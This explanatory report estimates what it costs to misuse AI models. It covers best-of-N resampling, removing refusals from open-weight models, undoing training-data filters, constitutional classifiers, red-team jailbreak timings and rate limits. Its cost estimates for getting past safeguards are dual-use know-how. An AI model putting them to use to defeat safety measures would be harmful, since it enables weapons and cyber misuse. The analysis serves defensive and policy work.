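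The results for the hosted models in the best-of-N study fit both accounts. On five of the six models, the unanswered share fell by a larger fraction between 1,000 and 10,000 tries than between 100 and 1,000. Biroli's account predicts this acceleration, but a Beta distribution also produces it until N is well above β. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, where hand-checking the answers had created an apparent ceiling.

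Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a change from a power law to an exponential. Unaltered requests followed a power law in their tests. When they added jailbreak text to the requests, failures on a small Llama model fell much faster. A stronger GPT model still followed a power law approximately, even with the added text. If p_min is the lowest success chance that any request can have, their formula for large N is

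1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) (1 − p_min)^N

where C and ν are constants. If some requests have chances arbitrarily close to zero, p_min is zero and only the power law remains. If the jailbreak gives even the safest request some minimum chance, the exponential factor takes over once N is well above 1/p_min.

Biroli attributes this exponential phase to the limited size of the test lists. Every finite list has a hardest request, and once the model has answered nearly all the others, the remaining failures shrink exponentially. In random subsets of Biroli's requests, the exponential phase began later when the subset was larger. This supports the explanation for Biroli's own data but does not directly test it on the jailbreaks that Halder and colleagues used. The two accounts predict much the same curve for a fixed list. They differ on whether p_min is a property of the model under attack or would keep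 falling as researchers added requests. Much longer lists could help settle this.

The choice matters most beyond the measured range. If 10% of requests remain unanswered after 1,000 tries, a constant exponent of 0.4 would leave about 0.6% unanswered after a million. If the exponent rose and averaged 0.8 between those two points, about 0.04% would remain. If every request had at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of being answered on each try, practically none would remain.

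Some requests might also have no chance of succeeding, in which case the curve would level off below 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request, but say that this needs testing at much larger N. Experiments cannot easily distinguish an impossible request from a very hard one. Even after 10,000 failures in a row, the chance of success per try could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. Under Biroli's stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

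Grading errors could hide such a ceiling. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that selecting from many answers can amplify a grader's false positives, so an impossible request may eventually appear to succeed. In a human audit of one of Biroli's models, only 14% of the answers the main grader flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those a stricter grader flagged. The main curves therefore partly reflect the grader's mistakes, so the repeat analysis with stricter grading is more convincing.

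The disagreement matters less than the starting values for most estimates of misuse cost, because it concerns the hardest requests and very large numbers of tries. A hosted provider may be able to prevent that many tries by limiting use.

### When another try adds nothing

These formulas all assume that each try is a new draw. If a model always picks the most likely token and its calculations never vary, an identical request gets an identical answer, and 1,000 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 tries in one of their own tests were the same try repeated, because neither the request nor the model's sampling varied. They reran the experiments.

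Any user can create variation by changing the wording, but control over the model's random sampling depends on the kind of access.

Someone who runs the weights on their own machine or a rented general-purpose one can choose any sampling settings. Ollama, a program for running models locally, has a default temperature of 0.8, which users can change. They can also remove the randomness altogether. Thinking Machines explained how to write software that gives the same answer to the same input regardless of how many other requests the machine is processing. On a service that runs open weights for its customers, the host decides which settings they can change.

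Some providers of closed models no longer let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature, or either of two related sampling settings, to a non-default value. Claude Opus 4.7 already did the same. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, developers report a similar error when they try to set the temperature. These providers still control the settings when a user has passed an identity check.

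If a provider fixes the sampling settings, users can't raise the temperature to get more varied answers. They can still resample, though, because answers may vary even at the default settings and users can reword their requests. To stop repeated tries, the provider therefore has to act on the requests or on the accounts that send them.

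## What does another try cost someone who has the weights?

Someone who runs an open-weight model in private pays for computing power, and no provider slows, watches or blocks the requests. A short answer from one of the largest open models costs a fraction of a cent. But this user rarely has a reason to send a refused request a thousand times, because removing the refusals usually costs less, and for many models somebody else has already done it.

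### Computing power and delay

GLM-5.2, a large open model that the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters. *GLM-5.2-FP8*, a page in Dell's section of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers a compressed version and lists three server configurations for running it, all with data-centre chips. At roughly one byte per parameter, the compressed weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume a price of $5 an hour for one H200, so such a server would cost $40 an hour.

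The price of a try on that server depends mostly on how many requests it handles at once. This example uses invented speeds and assumes each answer has 400 tokens. If the server handles one request at a time and produces 50 tokens a second, 1,000 tries take 2.2 hours and cost $89. If it handles many at once and produces 2,500 tokens a second in total, the same tries take less than three minutes and cost $1.78. Servers do process requests in batches, and repeated tries suit this well because no try has to wait for the result of another.

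At 2,500 tokens a second, the server produces a million tokens for $4.44. When Z.AI opened its own hosted version of GLM-5.2, it charged almost the same for output, $4.40 per million tokens, plus $1.40 per million tokens of input, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). At those prices, a 170-token request with a 400-token answer costs $0.002. Refusals are often shorter than full answers, so a failed try may cost less than a successful one. A try that starts a long task, such as writing and testing a program, costs much more.

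Smaller open models run on a personal computer, where each try costs little more than the electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a machine that draws 500 watts uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour. If it produces 50 tokens a second, it can write 450 answers of 400 tokens in that hour, at about 0.02 cents each.

No rate limit applies, so the delay depends on the hardware and on how long the user takes to find the one useful answer among the failures. Checking 1,000 answers at one second each takes about 17 minutes. For a short request, checking the answers is likely to be a bigger burden than paying for the computing.

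### The chance of being noticed

When someone runs the model privately, more tries do not raise the chance of being noticed, because nobody else receives the requests. Tse and colleagues explain that the developer also cannot trace an act of misuse back to its source.

A private user can still leave traces elsewhere. A cloud company knows who rented its machines, and a download site may require an account. The later steps of a misuse project, such as buying materials or breaking into a network, may also attract attention. But these risks don't depend on how many tries the user needed to get an answer.

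Preparation is the largest of the four costs for a private user. It includes getting the hardware, downloading the weights and learning to run them. It can also include removing the model's safeguards.

### Renting open weights from a host

A dedicated host does most of that preparation for the user, who opens an account and pays by the token at prices like Z.AI's. The host also receives every request, and how much harder this makes another try depends on what the host chooses to check.

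A company that hosts another developer's open-weight model has to supply its own safeguards. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an article in The Next Web, describes a small open-weight misuse classifier from the French developer Mistral that could help. It screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could put such a filter in front of any model it runs, and customers could not switch it off unless the host let them.

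Some hosts compete by offering fewer checks. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports on a company that launched a subscription to open-weight models with their safeguards already removed. The company advertises on its website that it retains no data by default and lets business customers set their own rules for what the model may do. It presents the service as a tool for security testing, content moderation and defence work, all of which can involve requests that an ordinary model refuses.

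Another try costs a customer of such a host about as little as it costs someone running the model privately, and the customer needs neither a server nor the skill to run one. The main difference is that the company could change its policy, start keeping records or shut down, and a government could press it to do any of these. The protection that hosting provides therefore depends on the least restrictive host that a user can find and pay.

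### When removal is cheaper than resampling

The average cost of a misuse project that needs m answers is F + mc/p. Safeguard removal adds to the setup cost F once and raises p for every later request. At a price of c per try, raising the chance of success from p₀ to p₁ saves c/p₀ − c/p₁ on each answer, so removal pays for itself once the number of answers exceeds

F / (c/p₀ − c/p₁).

In an invented example, a try costs $0.002 and a model answers a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, so each answer costs $2 on average. If a one-off removal costing $200 raises the chance of an answer to 0.9, each answer then costs about 0.2 cents in tries, and the savings cover the $200 after about 100 answers. The table varies the price of a try and the starting chance, keeping the $200 and the 0.9 fixed.

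| Price of a try | Chance before removal | Cost per answer before | Cost per answer after | Answers needed to recover $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.002 | 1 in 100 | $0.20 | $0.0022 | about 1,010 |
| $0.002 | 1 in 1,000 | $2 | $0.0022 | about 100 |
| $0.002 | 1 in 10,000 | $20 | $0.0022 | about 10 |
| $1 | 1 in 100 | $100 | $1.11 | about 2 |

The more reliably a model refuses, the sooner removing the safeguard becomes cheaper than resampling. Stronger refusal training therefore protects open weights less than one would expect from the resampling figures. If a developer cuts p₀ from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, resampling costs ten times as much, but removing the safeguard still costs $200.

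The calculation leaves out the user's time, and including it would favour removal even more. If checking each answer takes one second, a project that needs 50 useful answers would take about 14 hours of checking at p = 1/1,000 and about a minute at p = 0.9. The calculation also uses the same p for every request, although removal helps most with the few very hard requests that make resampling expensive.

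Resampling still makes sense for someone who needs only a few answers and would have to do the removal themselves. Three answers at $2 each cost $6, compared with $200 for the removal. Resampling loses this advantage if someone else has already published an altered copy of the model, because F is then only the cost of a download. Downloading the 750 gigabytes of GLM-5.2 would take about 17 hours on a 100-megabit connection, and a smaller model would take minutes. Anyone who can already run the original can run the altered copy on the same hardware.

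### What removal has cost

The $200 in the example matches a real case from 2023, when researchers used one graphics card and less than $200 of computing to cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about 1%. That model was weak by 2026 standards, and the largest open models now have more than ten times as many parameters, so $200 is not a direct estimate for them. Still, the case shows that a user can undo a model's refusals for a small fraction of what the model cost to train.

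Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether the model's refusals could be removed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained a near-final version, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used OpenAI's training system, which an ordinary user does not have, so the result shows what a skilled team can achieve.

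The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks, but added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are. A jailbreak test on an open model therefore shows how it behaves on a hosted service that runs the original weights, and gives little information about private use.

### Altered models in circulation

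*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The figure counts uploads, so it can include several versions of the same model, and it doesn't measure how capable the models are or how many people use them. But the list includes versions of recent large models. In November, Stokel-Walker found altered copies of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and an advertisement for an altered copy of Kimi K3.1, another leading Chinese model.

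The creator of one altered version of GLM-5.3 reports that it refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the creator's own tests. If those refusals were random, a user would need an average of 1.08 tries per answer. If the model always refuses the same requests, trying them again would fail, but the user could switch to a different altered copy. Someone who downloads a model from an anonymous account has to trust such claims or check them.

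Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards may not break those rules, because someone may have altered it for research, for security testing or to stop it from refusing harmless requests. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the change merely turns a model into "an answering machine". In early October 2026 the site took down an altered GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up others with similar descriptions and did not explain the difference. One of the remaining models requires users to accept conditions before downloading the files.

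Takedowns can still raise the cost for some people. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the results to everyone. In the break-even calculation, a takedown raises F from the cost of a download back towards the cost of removing the safeguards. This matters most to people who lack the skill to remove them, and has no effect on those who already have a copy. Tse and colleagues point out that one person who alters a model can put it in the hands of a large number of users, so a skilled person's $200 can serve thousands of unskilled people.

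### Models that hardly refuse

Some models have few safeguards for the user to remove. The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

If the model never refuses, p depends only on whether it can do the task, so a user gains nothing by removing refusals or resampling to get past them. The finding is limited because legitimate researchers ask many dual-use biology questions, and a model that answers all of them might still refuse a request that states a harmful purpose. Someone who hides the purpose would avoid such refusals.

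GLM-5.3 does not appear to be much harder to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of Z.AI's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. At 64%, a user would need fewer than two tries per answer on average if each try had the same chance of success. At $0.002 a try, spending $200 to remove the safeguards would then save about a tenth of a cent per answer, and the user would need about 178,000 answers to recover the money.

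### Repeated tries at tasks the model finds hard

Even when a model doesn't refuse, a try can fail because the model is not good enough. Resampling can then get more out of a limited model. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 developed exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit 72% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some vulnerabilities are harder to exploit than others.

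Repeated tries help only if the user can recognise a success. A program can check a thousand attempts at an exploit by running each one on a test machine to see whether it works. Advice about a laboratory procedure is much harder to check without doing the experiment, and a novice may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one that is confidently worded.

Wallace and colleagues tested a method that avoids this problem by asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. It did not improve gpt-oss's results on two biology tests, one on knowledge that experts rarely write down and one on troubleshooting experiments. That fits the idea that a model tends to repeat the same mistake when it lacks a piece of knowledge. Repeated tries therefore help someone with the weights more in hacking than in biology.

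The same study tried to find the most that a well-funded attacker could get from gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and knew how to train models, but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They trained the model further on biology, including practice with a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained on biology did better than human experts. That version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

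In OpenAI's internal tests, the specially trained versions mostly scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, the biology version performed about as well as o3. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The conclusion about gpt-oss's limits applies to a model from 2025. Later open models are much more capable, and trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on hacking tasks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The conclusion about refusals appears to hold for later models, since no later evidence suggests that refusals have become hard to remove. The study also distinguishes removing a model's refusals, which a user can do for a few hundred dollars or less, from making the model substantially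 more skilled, which may cost millions and require a team of specialists.

Removal can also make a model measurably worse, though the outcome is less certain for the very largest models. Wallace and colleagues avoided this loss with careful training, but a volunteer using a cheaper method may not. A moderate loss of quality adds little to the price of an answer. If a third of the answers became useless, the cost per useful answer in the earlier example would rise from 0.22 to 0.33 cents. The loss matters more for tasks the original model can barely do, because a slightly weaker model might never succeed at them.

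### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. Some developers therefore filter dangerous material out of the training text before they train the model. A model trained on the filtered text may still comply with a harmful request, but its answer will be vague or wrong, and a thousand more tries will mostly produce other wrong answers.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch with and without material related to biological threats. Keyword lists and a trained classifier removed about 8–9% of the data, according to the University of Oxford (2025), which took part. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on standard tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The UK AI Security Institute, another partner,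 describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such training as defences that developers add later.

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the request. A user who already has the right documents, or connects the model to a search engine that finds them, can therefore get around the filter without altering the weights. The user still loses some of the model's benefit, because they have to know what to look for. The researchers also found that filtering complements circuit breaking, the training method that interrupts harmful answers.

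Milder filtering may achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of models that differ only in their filtering.

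### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, made that kind of controlled comparison in October 2026 with protein language models. These models learn patterns in the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights. Filtering is one of the few safeguards available because the models don't hold conversations or refuse requests.

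The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of some of the training sets. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely affected other tasks. The effect grew with model size. Scaling up to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models' predictions of viral mutations only about a third as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions.

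Then the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing proteins and measured how much computing it took to match the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The added training slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins. In a smaller model where they measured the loss, it was less than a tenth of the gain on viral proteins.

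Larger models cost more to restore. The 3-billion-parameter model needed roughly three to six times as much computing as one with 650 million parameters. Nobody has shown that this trend continues to the largest language models, but even a hundredfold increase would keep the cost below $8,000.

Maiwald and colleagues also put a price on the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance*, estimating that one complete run of the further training took close to 10 hours on an H200, or about $50. Undoing the filter took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing refusal training does, but it still cost less than the 2023 removal. The filter compared well with other safeguards because those cost almost nothing to undo.

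Besides paying for computing, a user needs a suitable collection of the missing material and enough skill to train a model on it. Sequences for protein models are available in public databases, but for a language model somebody has to gather the dangerous documents, and a person who can do that may have less need of the model's help. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge both obstacles. As with removing refusals, one skilled person could do the work and publish the result, although the technical literature has far fewer examples of restored knowledge than of removed refusals.

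AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely release a model's weights. The evidence supports that argument when the concern is misuse by casual users or by people who lack the missing data, but not when it is misuse by a technically competent group with a few hundred dollars.

### How far tamper resistance has got

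Researchers have also tried to train refusals into a model that later training cannot easily remove. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that a user could undo the existing methods in minutes with a few dozen training examples. More than a year later, Maiwald and colleagues still call protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem, and report that a few hundred steps of training can restore what such methods suppress.

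In a newer approach, developers concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training and delete that part before release. One training run can then produce a complete version for vetted users and a reduced one for everyone else, which filtering cannot do. A user with the right data could still try to teach the reduced version the missing material, as with a filtered model.

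Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps or as a multiple of an earlier method's result. A better way to estimate misuse costs is to total the price of restoring a useful ability, including data and skilled labour, and compare it with the project's other costs. Renting a server for GLM-5.2 costs about $40 an hour, so running the model for five hours costs about as much as the 2023 removal. For the largest open models, hardware and the skill to operate it are a greater obstacle to private misuse than any safeguard in the weights, but a user who finds a permissive host needs neither the hardware nor the skill.

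## How much do filters and rate limits on a hosted service raise the cost?

A hosted provider can use misuse classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block the ones they classify as harmful. Suppose the main model would comply with a harmful request once in 100 tries, and a filter independently misses once in 100. Both have to fail on the same try, so the chance of success drops to 1 in 10,000. At one cent a try, the average cost of a harmful answer rises from $1 to $100.

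That is a hundredfold increase, but $100 would deter few people. A second filter that independently missed 1 in 100 would raise the average to $10,000. Real filters tend to miss some of the same requests, however, so the average would probably be lower. The fee for each try is also rarely the main obstacle. Someone has to do skilled work to find a request that the filter misses, and the failed attempts leave a record with the provider.

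### Random and consistent mistakes

If a filter misses 1% of harmful tries at random, any request will get past it if repeated enough times. But a filter that responds to the meaning of a request may give the same verdict on every version of it. It could then miss 1% of tries because it always misses one request in 100 and always catches the other 99. In the opening example, the chance of success on a single try is 1 in 10,000 in both cases. After 10,000 tries, it is 63% if the misses are random and 1% if they are consistent, and more tries would not raise the 1%.

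The table shows the effect of both kinds of filter on the uneven list of requests described earlier, where α = 0.4, β = 4 and the average chance of compliance is 9%.

| Tries at each request | No filter | Filter misses 1 try in 100 at random | Filter misses every version of 1 request in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 74% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 40% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 74% | 1% |

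A filter that misses at random has almost the same effect as reducing the number of tries. If p is the chance that one try succeeds without the filter and q is the filter's miss rate, N tries all fail with probability (1 − qp)^N, which is close to (1 − p)^(qN) when p is small. With q = 1/100, 10,000 tries through the filter succeed on 74% of the requests, as do 100 tries without it.

Real filters fall somewhere between these extremes, and users can also look for a way to disguise a request rather than reword it. Consistency then helps the user, because a disguise that gets past a filter once will probably do so again, perhaps with other requests too. If the disguise is a universal jailbreak, finding it adds to the setup cost F, and each later answer takes only a try or two. Tests of filters therefore usually measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

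### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each kind, software translates and paraphrases them to add variety, and the researchers train the filters on the results.

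One filter checks the request. The other checks the answer as the main model generates it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer. The filter has to react early because the service cannot take back text the user has already seen.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers that counted for all ten questions, though nine had them for more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model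 gave, no report had them for more than five.

The questions varied in difficulty, as in the best-of-N data. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. The researchers also think the scores overstated the usefulness of many high-scoring answers, because long answers full of loosely related detail could score well.

This prototype was too strict to sell because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests with jailbreaks unlike those in its training data, about 5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 86% for the same model without filters, a reduction of roughly 17 times. But the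 human testers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype and never attacked the version with the low refusal rate.

Another experiment in the paper tested each layer on a sample of prompts from the human testers. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own refusals alone, 2% after the researchers added the request filter, and 0.5% with both filters. The request filter stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The answer filter let through a quarter of the rest, far more than the 1 in 100 in the opening example. The testers had written these prompts to get past such filters, so ordinary harmful requests would probably succeed less often.

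### A cheaper second version

Filters that read requests and answers separately can miss an exchange that looks harmful only as a whole. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a filter that reads each answer alongside the request. This took about 50% more compute than the older pair, so they added a first stage called a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal calculations while it writes. Because the model has already done those calculations, the probe adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the service combined the two scores to decide whether to block.

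Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers. On attacks by human testers, the two text classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than with the probe's scores, so the probe caught some attacks that the text classifiers missed. A provider that wants its filters to multiply the cost of a successful attack gains more by adding a different kind of filter than by adding another of the same kind.

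The final system used about 3.5% as much computing as the older pair. If the older pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 paper, the new one adds less than 1%. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests. The newer paper reports that the older design flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the apparent improvement over the 0.38% from 2025, which the paper uses as its comparison, comes from the change of test. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so at most 0.05% of requests were wrongly refused.

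Testers made about 198,000 attempts on this system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, which the researchers defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. None of their attacks worked on all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
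| Filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| The same, with a smaller classifier as first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

Too few weaknesses were found to rank the last three systems, and even the improvement over the oldest is uncertain. If the final system were no better than the older pair, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and much effort.

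The 198,000 attempts would cost about $2,000 at one cent each. The 1,736 hours would cost about $87,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, so against a filter like this, skilled time costs far more than the attempts. The one successful tester needed 30 hours, but an attacker should expect to spend much longer, because the other testers searched and found nothing.

Getting past a filter may also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, the model's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A user who needs correct answers would then have to try more times and check the results. Newer research suggests that this loss disappears as models become more capable.

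### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On requests about biological misuse, the specialists needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The factor of 40 comes from one pair of systems, and the specialists had to invent a new jailbreak for the second, whereas for the first they found and applied a weakness that was already public. A developer can achieve much of that difference by fixing known weaknesses. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its specialists, but it also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

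The time needed to jailbreak a model varied widely, even among recent ones. Some systems gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Davies (2025), who leads the Institute's team that attacks safeguards, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the Institute's jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build a filter for one category of request and rely on the model's own refusals for the rest. The Institute found that more capable models were not reliably harder to attack, with almost no relation between scores on a science test and resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

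Davies also reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Like other jailbreak results for open models, this ratio applies to hosted services, where an open-weight model may have few added filters, and not to private use. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that specialists broke open-weight models about as quickly as the less well-defended closed models.

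The Decoder reports that in a later test, in 2026, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes that Davies reported for content outside biology, which suggests that at least one developer has extended its stronger defences to hacking.

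An automated search for a way past a model's refusals may take an expert only a few hours but still require a very large number of requests, which a provider could limit. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes a demonstration by the Institute's team. When an unnamed system refused a request about a lethal mixture, the team sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave detailed instructions.

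### The price of a search

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated the dollar cost of this kind of search in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined publicly known techniques into 1,000 random candidate jailbreaks and ran them on four hosted models. They counted a candidate as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains. An experienced tester also put together 500 candidates by hand.

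| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The cost estimate depends on the price of each attempt, how often candidate jailbreaks succeed, and how much the successful ones differ from each other. Ten jailbreaks that are small variations on one technique tend to succeed or fail together, so Timm and colleagues give them less weight than ten unrelated ones. They treat the cost as a relative measure of difficulty, since an attacker would need FAR.AI's tools to match that cost.

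In the full report behind FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a jailbreak counted if it worked in at least one domain, and most of those from the random search worked in only one. The report therefore supports a weaker claim than the announcement, which implies that $58 buys an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain.

If a universal jailbreak costs $58 to find and then works on three-quarters of tries at one cent each, 50 answers cost less than $59. Getting the same 50 answers by resampling through the filter in the opening example would cost $5,000. Counting only fees, misusing the two weaker hosted models cost about as little as misusing the open model whose refusals researchers removed for less than $200 in 2023. The provider can still block the jailbreak after discovering it.

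The $14,000 is a lower limit for this method of search, and an attacker with a better method might pay less. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. They also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, although the Institute's specialists had needed only six hours to find one. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI ran its tests, but the difference is still a reason not to treat a zero in the table as proof of security.

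Filters probably explain much of GPT-5.6 Sol's strong result. OpenAI reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in its own tests with cyber jailbreaks, while Sol's successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. If refusals had been Sol's only protection, FAR.AI would probably have found at least a few working jailbreaks, though its tests used different attacks from OpenAI's.

Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 did equally well, disclosed in November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a separate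 six-week delay in training the company's next model was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Securing the weights also matters for misuse, since a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter.

### What a rate limit does

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, so repeated tries take longer. In the opening example, a success takes 10,000 tries on average, which means 10 days at 1,000 requests a day and more than three months at 100 a day. The fee is $100 in both cases. A limit therefore matters most to someone who is in a hurry, or who needs many answers for a misuse project and has no universal jailbreak.

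If the user has a fixed amount of time, a rate limit reduces how many tries they can make. This alone has a limited effect, because success rises slowly with more tries. With α = 0.4, cutting the number of tries to a tenth multiplies the share of requests that stay unanswered by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. A cut from 1,000 tries to 100 lowers the success rate from 89% to 74%. The user loses some of the harder requests but still gets answers to nearly all the easy ones.

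The same cut from 1,000 tries to 100 has a much larger effect when there is a filter. If the filter misses 1 in 100 tries at random, the cut lowers the success rate from 40% to 8%. The chance of success is almost proportional to the number of tries below about 1/p tries, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. The filter makes p so small that most requests are still in that range. Without a filter, most requests have already succeeded by the time the limit takes effect.

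A limit on all requests also restricts legitimate heavy users, so a provider cannot set it very low. A limit on blocked requests mostly avoids this problem. If a filter wrongly blocks at most 0.05% of ordinary requests, a customer who sends 200 a day would be blocked at most about once every 10 days. If the provider suspended access for the rest of the day after 10 blocks, that customer would hardly ever reach the limit, but someone with 99% of their tries blocked would get only about 10 tries a day and need nearly three years to make 10,000. Both of Anthropic's papers report more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, so chemists and biologists would reach the limit more often than other customers.

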